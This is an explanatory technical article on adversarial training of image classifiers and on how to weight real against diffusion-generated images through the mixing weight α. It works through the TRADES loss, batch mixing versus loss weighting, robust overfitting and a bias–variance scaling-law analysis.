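# Weighting real and synthetic data in robust training

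## What robust training is and why it needs more data

Robust training teaches an image classifier to give the same answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to the input. This is usually done by adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from images that an attack has altered to raise its error as much as possible. Adversarial training needs much more data than ordinary training, and labelled photographs are costly to collect, so since about 2021 practitioners have added images from a generative model to their training sets. They then have to decide how much each kind of image should count. The mixing weight, α, is the share of the training objective that goes to the original labelled images (the real data); the rest goes to the generated ones.

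An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from an ordinary one, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers cap the size of the difference with a perturbation limit, ε. In most work on images, the limit applies to each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, the usual limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

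A classifier therefore has two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly no matter which alteration within the limit an attacker chooses. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can also leave an image unaltered.

### The training objective and the attack inside it

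Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, (x, y) for an image and its label drawn from the data distribution D, δ for the alteration, and L for the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The condition under the maximum limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss under that attack.

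Adversarial training can favor a different classifier than ordinary training does. Take the input x = (1.0, 0.2), whose correct class is "positive", and two classifiers that predict "positive" when their score is above zero. Classifier A's score is x₁ + 2x₂, and classifier B's is 1.2x₁. On the unaltered input, A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.2. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), is then 0.22 for A and 0.26 for B, so ordinary training favors A. Now suppose an attacker can change each input value by up to ε = 0.3. This can lower A's score by 0.3 × (1 + 2) = 0.9, but B's by only 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. The scores drop to 0.50 for A and 0.84 for B, and the losses rise to 0.47 and 0.36, so adversarial training favors B. A does worse under attack because it relies heavily on x₂, which is so small that the attacker can push it below zero.

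For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within the limit, finds for every pixel the direction that raises the loss, moves each pixel a small fixed step η that way, cuts back any pixel that has strayed beyond ε, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

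The symbol Π_ε stands for the step that cuts the perturbation back to within the limit ε. Restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image gave similar final losses, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that PGD usually gets near the worst case. The paper's best CIFAR-10 network reached 46% robust accuracy, a record at the time.

### TRADES, AutoAttack and RobustBench

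Much of the later work replaces the plain adversarial loss with one called TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that robust error is the sum of two things: the inputs that the model gets wrong outright, and the inputs that it gets right but that lie so near its decision boundary that an allowed alteration tips them over. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

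$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

D measures how far the prediction on the altered image x′ has moved from the prediction on x. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ where later papers write β.) A larger β raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy. When they raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a modest CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. β sets the balance between the clean term and the stability term on every image, and is separate from the mixing weight α, which sets the balance between sources of images. The stability term contains no label, so it can be computed on unlabeled images, which turned out to matter a good deal for the data question.

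Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to tighten this bound. AutoAttack runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a method that looks for the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer, and a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. For all but one of 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than ten points. The figure for TRADES fell from 56.4% to 53.1%. Figures from before 2020 therefore tend to overstate robustness and are not directly comparable with later ones.

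AutoAttack became the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard set up by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020). They fixed the perturbation limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet. They excluded randomised classifiers and a few other designs that make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. They marked every entry trained with extra data, because such data "gives a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy". According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind. The ten CIFAR-10 entries that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from it range from 43.2% to 70.7% robust accuracy. Robust models have come closer to ordinary ones in clean accuracy, but *VanillaBench* still measured a substantial gap, especially on CIFAR-100.

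### Why the training data runs short

The need for more data first showed up as a gap between training and test results. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network adversarially on CIFAR-10. It classified almost all the training images correctly, even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. Its accuracy on unattacked test images was about 87%, so the failure to generalize was mainly in robustness.

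To find out whether a better algorithm could close the gap, they studied a case simple enough to allow proofs. A label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input is x = yθ* plus Gaussian noise in each of d coordinates. The vector θ* has length √d, with coordinates about 1 in size, and the noise has standard deviation σ equal to a small constant times d^(1/4). For large d, the noise in any single coordinate is much larger than the signal, so a classifier has to combine weak evidence from all of them.

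One labelled example (x, y) is enough for ordinary accuracy. A classifier can set w = yx and label a new input by the sign of its inner product with w. The signal contributes about d to that product and the noise about σ²√d, which is a small fraction of d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this classifier's error is at most 1% with high probability.

An attacker who moves every coordinate by ε against the classifier lowers the product by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. With one training example, w is mostly noise and each coordinate is about σ in size, so the drop is about εdσ. That exceeds the signal d once ε is larger than roughly 1/σ. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in w to σ/√n per coordinate and the drop to εdσ/√n, which falls below d once n is larger than about ε²σ², or about ε²√d. The theorem has the same form, with a constant times ε²√d examples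 sufficing for ε up to 1/4.

The result also includes a lower bound: with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm can get its robust error appreciably below one half. A classifier that always gives the same answer already has a robust error of one half. So at a fixed ε, quadrupling the number of dimensions, d, roughly doubles the examples that a robust classifier needs, while the ordinary classifier still needs one.

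It is less clear how far this applies to photographs. In the same paper, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model, whose coordinates take only two values. There, a simple thresholding step reduces the data needed for robust accuracy to the amount needed for ordinary accuracy, so the need for extra data depends on the data's distribution. They think this is why MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, had proved so much easier than CIFAR-10. For colour images, the theorem makes a data shortage plausible but doesn't give its size. Their experiments support this, since on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off at smaller training sets than robust accuracy did.

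Training an ordinary deep network for longer usually does no harm. But *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls, even though the training loss keeps improving. The paper calls this robust overfitting. The accuracies in the table are converted from the paper's error rates.

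| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The figures in the "best" column are slightly too high because Rice and colleagues picked the peak using the test set, and the final ImageNet figure varies widely from one epoch (one pass through the data) to the next, but the losses are still large. Plain PGD training matched TRADES when stopped at its peak, so much of the apparent algorithmic progress came from when people stopped training. Rice and colleagues then tried common remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large parameters and two popular ways of distorting or blending the training images. None of them beat early stopping. The one partial exception was a method that added unlabelled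 images, and its results still varied wildly between epochs.

### Where the extra data came from

Several groups proposed unlabelled images as a remedy in 2019. Others built most on robust self-training, which Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues introduced in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled data and used it to assign a label, called a pseudo-label, to every unlabelled image. They then trained a robust classifier on both sets together using the TRADES loss, with a setting that could make the pseudo-labelled images count for less. The approach works because the labelled data are already enough to train an *accurate* classifier, and the robust one mainly needs more inputs. They proved that, in the Gaussian model above, robust training needs only as many labels as ordinary accuracy requires, and unlabelled examples can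 supply the rest.

For CIFAR-10, "Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" took 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. It used a classifier to find images that resembled the ten classes and left out any that were too close to the test set. Robust accuracy rose to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES on the labelled images alone (AutoAttack later measured 59.5% and 53.1%). Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy, so the extra data did not improve robustness without the robust loss.

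Their SVHN experiment is the cleaner test because the true labels of the extra images were known. Training on 73,000 labelled images gave a robust accuracy of 75.3%. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, and replacing the pseudo-labels with the true labels raised it only to 86.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from adding the images rather than from knowing their true labels.

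An audit by Prabhu and Birhane, *Large image datasets* (2020), identified offensive categories among the labels of Tiny Images. MIT took the dataset down that summer and asked researchers to delete their copies (The Next Web, 2020). The dataset's creators explained that they had gathered the images automatically from a list of nouns, and that the 80 million images were too many and too small to check by hand.

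The loss mattered because the extra images had greatly improved robust accuracy. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) noted in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.9% with additional data and 57.1% without. They closed that gap without outside images, reaching 66.1%. They trained generative models on only the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images, drew new images from them, pseudo-labelled those with an ordinary classifier, and combined the generated and original images using a mixing factor α.

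Xing, Song and Cheng, in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, observed that synthetic images improve robustness even though they carry no information beyond the original labelled data. Training on them has become standard. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) takes the state-of-the-art method to be adversarial training on images from diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step. Its CIFAR-10 experiments use up to 50 million synthetic images.

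If every image counts equally, real data made up 9% of the training objective in Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, and it makes up only 0.1% when there are 50 million generated images. The real images are the only ones that certainly come from the distribution the classifier will be tested on, but there are far too few of them. Generated images can be produced in any quantity, but they inherit the generator's errors. Training on both therefore requires deciding how much weight to give each source.

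## Writing the weighted objective and putting it into a training run

Gowal and colleagues put this decision into the training objective as a single number. They compute one adversarial loss on the real images and another on the generated images, and add the two with weights α and 1 − α:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{real}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]\;+\;(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{gen}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,c(x))\Big]$$

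The α term averages the adversarial training loss from the previous section over the original training set and its labels. The 1 − α term averages the same loss over generated images, with pseudo-labels c(x) from an ordinary classifier.

Both terms are averages, so the sizes of the two sets don't appear in the formula. A million generated images at 1 − α = 0.7 have the same total weight as fifty thousand.

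At α = 1 the generated term disappears, leaving ordinary adversarial training. At α = 0 the robust classifier never trains on a real image, although the real images were still used to train the generator and the labelling classifier. The generated term is defined as an average over everything the generator could produce, but Gowal and colleagues drew a finite set before training, usually 1 million images for CIFAR-10, and stored it.

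The paper also gives an equivalent description that is closer to what a computer does. The computer picks a random number between 0 and 1, takes a random real image if the number is at most α and a generated one otherwise, and does adversarial training on that image. The weighted objective is therefore ordinary adversarial training on a blend of two distributions, where α is the proportion of real images.

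### From the formula to a batch

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient of the two averages from a batch of a few hundred images, updates the model and draws another batch, so training never computes the averages in full. The weight can enter this loop in three common ways, and papers don't always make clear which one they use.

With loss weighting, the batch can contain real and generated images in any proportion. The program averages the loss separately over the real and the generated images in the batch, multiplies the real average by α and the generated average by 1 − α, and adds the results.

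With batch mixing, a share α of every batch is real and all images in the batch count equally. Gowal and colleagues used this method. At α = 0.3, their batches of 1,024 would hold 307 real images and 717 generated ones.

With pooling, the program puts all n real and m generated images into one set, draws from it at random and counts every image equally, so nobody has to set α.

Loss weighting and batch mixing have the same expected gradient, αG_r + (1 − α)G_g, where G_r is the gradient of the average loss on real data and G_g is the gradient of the average loss on generated data. Loss weighting estimates G_r and G_g with two batch averages and multiplies them by α and 1 − α. Batch mixing takes a plain average in which a fraction α of the terms estimate G_r and the rest estimate G_g.

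The noise around that expected gradient is different. Suppose that the gradient of a single image has variance v, whichever source it comes from, and that a share s of the B images in a batch is real. The variance of the loss-weighted estimate is then

$$\frac{v}{B}\left[\frac{\alpha^2}{s}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-s}\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 when s = α, which is batch mixing, and is larger for every other s. With 50,000 real images, 1 million generated ones and α = 0.3, batches that follow the proportions of the stored data have s = 0.048. The bracket is then 2.4, so loss weighting would need batches 2.4 times as large to get gradients as precise as those from batch mixing. With 5 million generated images and α = 0.2, the factor is 4.7. A batch of 1,024 would then hold about ten real images, which would have to supply a fifth of the gradient.

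*Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) proves this inequality for any number of data sources. Weighting the loss and changing the sampling rates both give unbiased estimates of the same gradient, but the variance under loss weighting is at least as large as under changed sampling rates. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) makes the same comparison for classes of unequal size and points out that the variance of the updates governs how an optimizer converges.

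The noise may also affect where training ends up. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) analyses a one-dimensional loss with two valleys, each the minimum for one of two data sources. With resampling, the noise is about equally strong in both valleys, and SGD with a small learning rate spends most of its time in the deeper one. With reweighting, examples from the undersampled source are drawn rarely and have large weights. This makes the noise stronger in that source's valley, so training can leave it even when it is the deeper one. A deep network differs greatly from this toy problem, but the result is a reason to prefer batch mixing when real images are a tiny part of the stored data.

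If gradients vary more across real images than across generated ones, the gradient estimate is least noisy when real images make up somewhat more than a share α of the batch and coefficients on the loss correct for the excess. The expected gradients of the two methods match exactly only if the loss on one image doesn't depend on the others in its batch. Batch normalization breaks that condition because it rescales a network's internal values using statistics of the whole batch, so a network that uses it will train slightly differently under the two methods.

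A program should not apply the weight twice. If a batch is already 30% real and the code also multiplies each real image's loss by 0.3 and each generated image's loss by 0.7, the effective α is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 0.16.

### What pooling does to α

Pooling changes the objective itself. The plain average over n + m images is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}\,(\text{average over real})+\frac{m}{n+m}\,(\text{average over generated}),$$

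so pooling fixes α at n/(n + m). For 50,000 real and 1 million generated images, that is 0.048. Every further generated image lowers it, and Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, object to pooling for this reason: as m grows, the model becomes only as good as one trained on the substitute data alone.

To reach α = 0.3 by pooling with 50,000 real images, one would have to keep only about 117,000 of the million generated images and discard the other 88%. Alternatively, one could keep all the generated images and have each real image appear about 8.6 times, either by putting copies in the pool or, equivalently, by sampling the real images more often.

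### How much each image counts

A worked recipe shows what the weight means for single images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used batch mixing on CIFAR-10 with images from a newer diffusion model. They defined an epoch as 50,000 draws however many generated images they had stored, so an epoch took the same time with 1 million generated images as with 50 million. (One full pass over the pooled set of 1.05 million images would take 21 times as long.)

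With 1 million generated images they set α to 0.3. Each epoch then consisted of 15,000 real and 35,000 generated draws. Over 400 epochs that makes 6 million real draws spread over 50,000 images, or 120 for each image, and 14 million generated draws spread over a million images, or 14 for each. A real image therefore counts about 8.6 times as much as a generated one. In general the ratio is

$$\frac{\alpha/n}{(1-\alpha)/m}=\frac{\alpha\,m}{(1-\alpha)\,n}.$$

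Under pooling the same 20 million draws would give every image, real or generated, about 19 appearances.

With 5 million generated images and α = 0.2, each epoch draws 10,000 real images and 40,000 generated ones. After 400 epochs, each real image has appeared 80 times and each generated one 3.2 times on average. The table also includes the smallest generated set that Wang and colleagues tried and the run that produced their best CIFAR-10 model.

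| Generated images | α | Epochs | Draws per real image | Draws per generated image | Weight of one real image relative to one generated image | α under pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.3 | 400 | 120 | 280 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 0.3 | 400 | 120 | 14 | 8.6 | 0.048 |
| 5 million | 0.2 | 400 | 80 | 3.2 | 25 | 0.0099 |
| 50 million | 0.2 | 2,000 | 400 | 1.6 | 250 | 0.0010 |

How much a single image counts depends on the number of images as well as on α. At α = 0.3 with only 50,000 generated images, a real image counts for less than half as much as a generated one. Wang and colleagues lowered α from 0.3 to 0.2 when they had more than a million generated images, but the weight of each real image relative to each generated one still went up, because the generated weight was spread over so many more images.

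The figures for real images are slightly too low because Wang and colleagues held back the first 1,024 training images to decide which version of the model to keep. That left 48,976 to train on, each drawn about 122 times in the 1-million run. The draws differ because the program randomly crops and flips the image each time and then runs a new attack on it.

Mixing in generated data also reduces how often training reuses each real image. Over 400 epochs, each real image is drawn 120 times, compared with 400 times without generated data. Lowering α at a fixed total number of draws reduces the draws of real images, and lengthening the run restores some of them.

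### The same weight under other names

Authors name and define the weight differently, and two of the names are misleading.

Wang and colleagues call α the "original-to-generated ratio", though it is the share of images that are real. Their value of 0.3 means three real images for every seven generated ones. Reading it as a literal ratio, with 0.3 real images for each generated one, would give an α of 0.23.

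*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) covers certified training, which produces classifiers with a mathematical guarantee that, for certain inputs, no alteration within the limit can change the answer. The paper uses the opposite phrase, "generated-to-real ratio", for the same mixture of 30% real and 70% generated images. It sets the ratio in the data loader, the part of the program that feeds images to the model, so that an epoch includes 35,000 generated images.

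Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, guide a diffusion model towards images whose classes are easier to tell apart. They say the weight η controls "the weights of synthetic data", but in their formula η multiplies the average over the real data, so a larger η means less weight on synthetic data. Their theoretical analysis does not use η. It uses a pooled estimate, which fixes the weight at n/(n + m).

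Jain and colleagues use α for the opposite share, the weight on surrogate data. Surrogate data is any cheaper substitute for data from the distribution of interest.

| Source | Name or symbol | What it measures | Mixing weight α as used here | Example equal to α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | mixing factor α | real share | α | 0.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | original-to-generated ratio | real share of each batch | the stated value | 0.3 |
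| Ouyang and colleagues | η | coefficient on the real average | η | 0.3 |
| Jain and colleagues | α | coefficient on the surrogate average | 1 − their α | 0.7 |
| Altstidl and colleagues | generated-to-real ratio | real and generated percentages in each epoch | the real percentage | 30% real, 70% generated |

If a training script asks for the generated fraction, α = 0.3 must be entered as 0.7. These papers also use α and β for other quantities. Wang and colleagues use α for the step size of the PGD attack, Ouyang and colleagues use α with a subscript for the diffusion model's noise schedule, and Jain and colleagues use β for a scaling-law exponent unrelated to the β in TRADES.

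### Why α is not the TRADES β

In most of these experiments the loss inside each average is TRADES, the sum of a clean term and β times a stability term. Putting it into the weighted objective gives four terms. Their coefficients at α = 0.3 and β = 5 are:

| | Clean term | Stability term |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | α = 0.3 | αβ = 1.5 |
| Generated images | 1 − α = 0.7 | (1 − α)β = 3.5 |

Changing α moves weight between the rows and leaves the ratio within each row at 1 to 5, while changing β moves weight between the columns and leaves the real images with 30% of each column. α can also be used without β. For ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues set α to 0.8 and used the plain adversarial loss, which has no β.

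The stability term contains no label, so the labelling classifier's mistakes enter the objective only through the clean term on generated images. That term's coefficient is 0.7 out of a total of 6, and increasing either α or β shrinks this fraction.

The effects of α and β are harder to separate in the results, because both affect clean and robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues varied β while holding α at 0.3 and using 1 million generated images. Raising β from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 62.3% to 63.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 91.1%. Raising β to 8 lowered clean accuracy to 90.3% and robust accuracy to 63.2%.

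Wang and colleagues read this as a contrast with the original TRADES results, where robustness kept rising with β. The evidence for a real decline is weak, because the drop after β = 5 is only 0.16 points, and the standard deviation was 0.12 points when they trained one configuration five times. The original TRADES sweep ended at β = 5, so the two sets of results agree over the range they share. The safer reading is that, with this much generated data, raising β beyond about 5 lowers clean accuracy without improving robustness.

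These results don't show which pair of α and β works best. Wang and colleagues varied β at only one α, and they did not report repeating that search when they varied α. Their settings for other datasets don't help either, because both values change at once. They set β to 6 on SVHN and 8 on TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, while α ranges from 0.2 to 0.4. At the speed they report for their smaller network, a 400-epoch run takes about 23 hours on four A100 graphics processors, so trying seven values of β at each of five values of α would take over a month. After a large change to α, it is still worth trying a few values of β again, because a gain that seems to come from the new α may only reflect a different balance between clean and robust accuracy.

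### One training step

The pseudocode below combines batch mixing with the TRADES loss. The first comment gives the values Wang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 with 1 million generated images.

```
# B = 512, alpha = 0.3, beta = 5, eps = 8/255, step = 2/255

n_real   = round(alpha * B)                      # 154 images
x_r, y_r = draw(real_set, n_real)                # original labels
x_g, y_g = draw(generated_set, B - n_real)       # pseudo-labels
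x, y     = join(x_r, x_g), join(y_r, y_g)
x        = random_crop_and_flip(x)

x_adv = x + small_random_noise
repeat 10 times:                                 # the attack
    g     = gradient of KL(model(x), model(x_adv)) w.r.t. x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + step * sign(g)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - eps, x + eps)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)                    # valid pixel values

per_image = cross_entropy(model(x), y)
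            + beta * KL(model(x), model(x_adv))
loss      = mean(per_image)
update the model's parameters by SGD on loss
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TRADES uses to measure how far the prediction has moved. The weight α appears only in the line that sets the number of real images, because the plain mean at the end weights the real and synthetic losses by their shares of the batch.

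For loss weighting, the batch can have any composition that includes both sources, and the line that computes the loss becomes:

```
loss = alpha * mean(per_image over real images)
       + (1 - alpha) * mean(per_image over generated images)
```

The choice of method matters more in robust training than in ordinary training because the attack takes ten gradient computations for every image in the batch, whatever its weight in the loss. If the loss is weighted but batches keep the proportions of the stored data, nearly all of that computation goes into generated images, and the gradient is still noisy because each batch has few real ones.

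## What the weight balances: bias against variance

Real and generated data lead to different kinds of error. A model trained on a small real set is right on average, but another sample of the same size would have given a somewhat different model. This variation between samples is the variance. With enough generated examples the variance almost disappears, but the model learns the generator's distribution instead of the real one. The resulting error, the bias, remains however many examples the generator produces. The weight α determines how much of each error the model has.

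The most detailed analyses of this trade-off are by Jain and colleagues and by Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (*Beyond Real Data*, 2026). Their theorems and experiments all concern ordinary loss, with no attacks on the inputs. They explain what α balances, but their best values of α don't carry over to robust training.

### Estimating an average from two sources

Jain and colleagues begin with a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each real example is a list of d numbers, equal to an unknown true mean θ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. Generated examples have the same kind of noise around a different mean, θ_g. The task is to estimate θ from n real and m generated examples. The generator bias is the squared distance between the two means, B = ‖θ_g − θ‖².

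Minimizing the weighted squared loss gives a weighted average of the two sample means. With α on the real data (Jain and colleagues put it on the other source), the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\alpha\,\bar x_{r}+(1-\alpha)\,\bar x_{g}.$$

Its distance from the truth has three parts:

$$\hat\theta-\theta=\alpha(\bar x_r-\theta)+(1-\alpha)(\bar x_g-\theta_g)+(1-\alpha)(\theta_g-\theta).$$

The first part is the noise in the real sample. Averaging n examples leaves a variance of 1/n in each of d coordinates, so the expected squared length of that noise is d/n before the weight. The second part is the noise in the generated sample, with d/m in place of d/n. The third is the generator's bias, which is fixed. The two noises are independent and average to zero, so the cross terms vanish and the expected squared lengths add up:

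$$\text{Error}(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)^2B+\left[\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m}+\frac{\alpha^2}{n}\right]d.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives α·d/n = (1 − α)(B + d/m), and therefore

$$\alpha^*=\frac{B+d/m}{B+d/m+d/n},\qquad \text{Error}(\alpha^*)=\frac{(B+d/m)\,(d/n)}{B+d/m+d/n}.$$

Here d/n is the error from using real data alone, and B + d/m is the error from using generated data alone. Each source gets a weight proportional to the *other* source's error. If the two errors are equal, α is one half and mixing halves the error.

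For a generator without bias, the formula reduces to α* = n/(n + m), which is pooling. Any bias makes the best α larger, so pooling is right only when a generated example is as good as a real one. With bias, α* falls only to B/(B + d/n) as m grows without limit, so the real data keeps some weight however much generated data there is. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) finds that equal weights can also be suboptimal when a learner repeatedly retrains on its own output.

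### A worked example

With d = 100, n = 1,000, m = 10,000 and B = 0.1, real data alone gives an error of 100/1,000 = 0.100. Generated data alone gives 0.1 + 100/10,000 = 0.110, which is slightly worse even though there are ten times as many examples.

Pooling sets α to 1,000/11,000, or 0.091. The bias term is then 0.909² × 0.1 = 0.083 and the noise term is 100/11,000 = 0.009, for a total error of 0.092. The best α is 0.11/0.21, or about 0.52, which gives an error of about 0.052. Compared with using real data alone, pooling therefore reduces the error by about 8%, and the best weighting reduces it by 48%.

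The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of generated data. Real data alone always gives 0.100.

| Generated examples (m) | Error, generated only | α under pooling | Error, pooling | Best α | Error at best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.52 | 0.052 |
| 100,000 | 0.101 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| unlimited | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

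Pooling works best with 1,000 generated examples. Beyond that, the added bias outweighs the reduction in noise, and with 100,000 examples nearly all the benefit is gone. The error at the best α keeps falling as m grows, but most of the improvement comes early. Going from 10,000 examples to an unlimited number lowers the error only from 0.052 to 0.050. The remaining error comes from the generator's bias and the small real sample, and more generated data changes neither.

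Small deviations from the best value, α*, add little error. The error exceeds its minimum by (B + d/m + d/n)(α − α*)², so with 10,000 generated examples, a deviation of 0.1 adds only 0.002, but a deviation of 0.3 adds 0.019, more than a third of the minimum.

The derivation assumes that the generated examples are independent of the real ones. In robust training they usually aren't, because the generator has learned from the same images as the classifier. In the extreme case, the generator's mean is exactly the real sample mean, so it repeats that sample's noise. The error becomes d/n + (1 − α)²d/m, and the best α is 1, which gives the generated examples no weight. Generators trained on the same images do help in practice, so the benefit must come from something that estimating an average leaves out.

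### Why a poor source can still help

The error at the best α is below d/n for every finite B, so even a bad generator helps a little. If B is 10, a hundred times larger than before, and m is still 10,000, the best α is 0.990 and the error is 0.0990 instead of 0.100.

That 1% gain is easy to lose. Mixing gives a lower error than real data alone only when α is between 2α* − 1 and 1. For B = 0.1 this range is 0.05 to 1, so almost any mixture helps. For B = 10 it is 0.98 to 1, and at α = 0.9 the error is 0.181, nearly double that of real data alone.

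If B is known, one can always give a bad source a small enough weight to improve the estimate. Stein's paradox is that one can choose the weight without knowing B and still be sure of an improvement on average. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that in three or more dimensions the sample mean is not the best estimate of a Gaussian mean when the loss is total squared error. In 1961 James and Stein gave an explicit estimator that does better whatever the true mean is. It moves the sample mean towards a fixed point by an amount calculated from the data.

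The same calculation works for α. The squared distance between the real and generated sample means can be measured, and on average it equals B + d/m + d/n, the denominator of the best α. Putting the measured distance into the formula, with James and Stein's correction of d to d − 2, gives

$$\hat\alpha=1-\frac{(d-2)/n}{\|\bar x_r-\bar x_g\|^2}.$$

In the worked example, the squared distance averages 0.21, which gives an α of about 0.53. The resulting error is about 0.054, close to the 0.052 that knowing B would give. In one or two dimensions, the numerator is negative or zero and the method fails.

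Two limits on the paradox matter for generated data. The statistician Toyoaki Akai notes that the estimator's gain is sizeable only when the true mean lies in a small region around the point that the estimate moves towards. The guarantee also covers only the total error, so single coordinates can get worse. TU Berlin's *James–Stein Estimation* lists overlooking this among common mistakes.

This kind of gain also doesn't require an informative generator, because moving the estimate towards any point fixed in advance, such as zero, would guarantee some improvement. So a small gain from adding generated data is weak evidence that the generator has learned anything useful.

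### A scaling law for trained models

Jain and colleagues prove that the error has the same form beyond averages, for a broad class of smooth models, when examples far outnumber parameters. The result holds at least over a range of α that includes the best value. The terms d/n and d/m become the sampling errors of the two sources, and the bias B becomes gᵀH⁻¹g. Here g is the gradient of the generated-data loss at the parameters that are best for real data, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the real loss at those parameters.

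B therefore measures how strongly the generated data pulls the model away from the parameters that suit real data. If that pull is small, the generated data reduces the error, even if the generated and real images differ greatly in other respects.

Deep networks break the assumption about parameters, and their errors usually fall more slowly than 1/n. For the general case, Jain and colleagues propose a scaling law, an approximate formula for the test error at any n, m and α. With α on the real data it reads

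$$R(\alpha)-R_*\approx(1-\alpha)^2R_g(\infty)+\Big[(1-\alpha)^2\big(R_g(m)-R_g(\infty)\big)^{1/\beta}+\alpha^2R_r(n)^{1/\beta}\Big]^{\beta}.$$

R_* is the lowest error that any model could reach. R_r(n) is the excess over it after training on n real examples, and R_g(m) is the excess after training on m generated ones. R_g(∞) is the excess that remains with unlimited generated data, and it corresponds to B. R_r(n) falls as n^(−β), so the exponent β describes how quickly more real data helps.

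Raising an error to the power 1/β turns it into a quantity proportional to 1/n. The bracket adds these quantities with squared weights, as in the averaging problem, and the outer exponent β turns the sum back into an error. With β = 1, the law is the formula for averages. It gives the error of real data alone at α = 1 and the error of generated data alone at α = 0.

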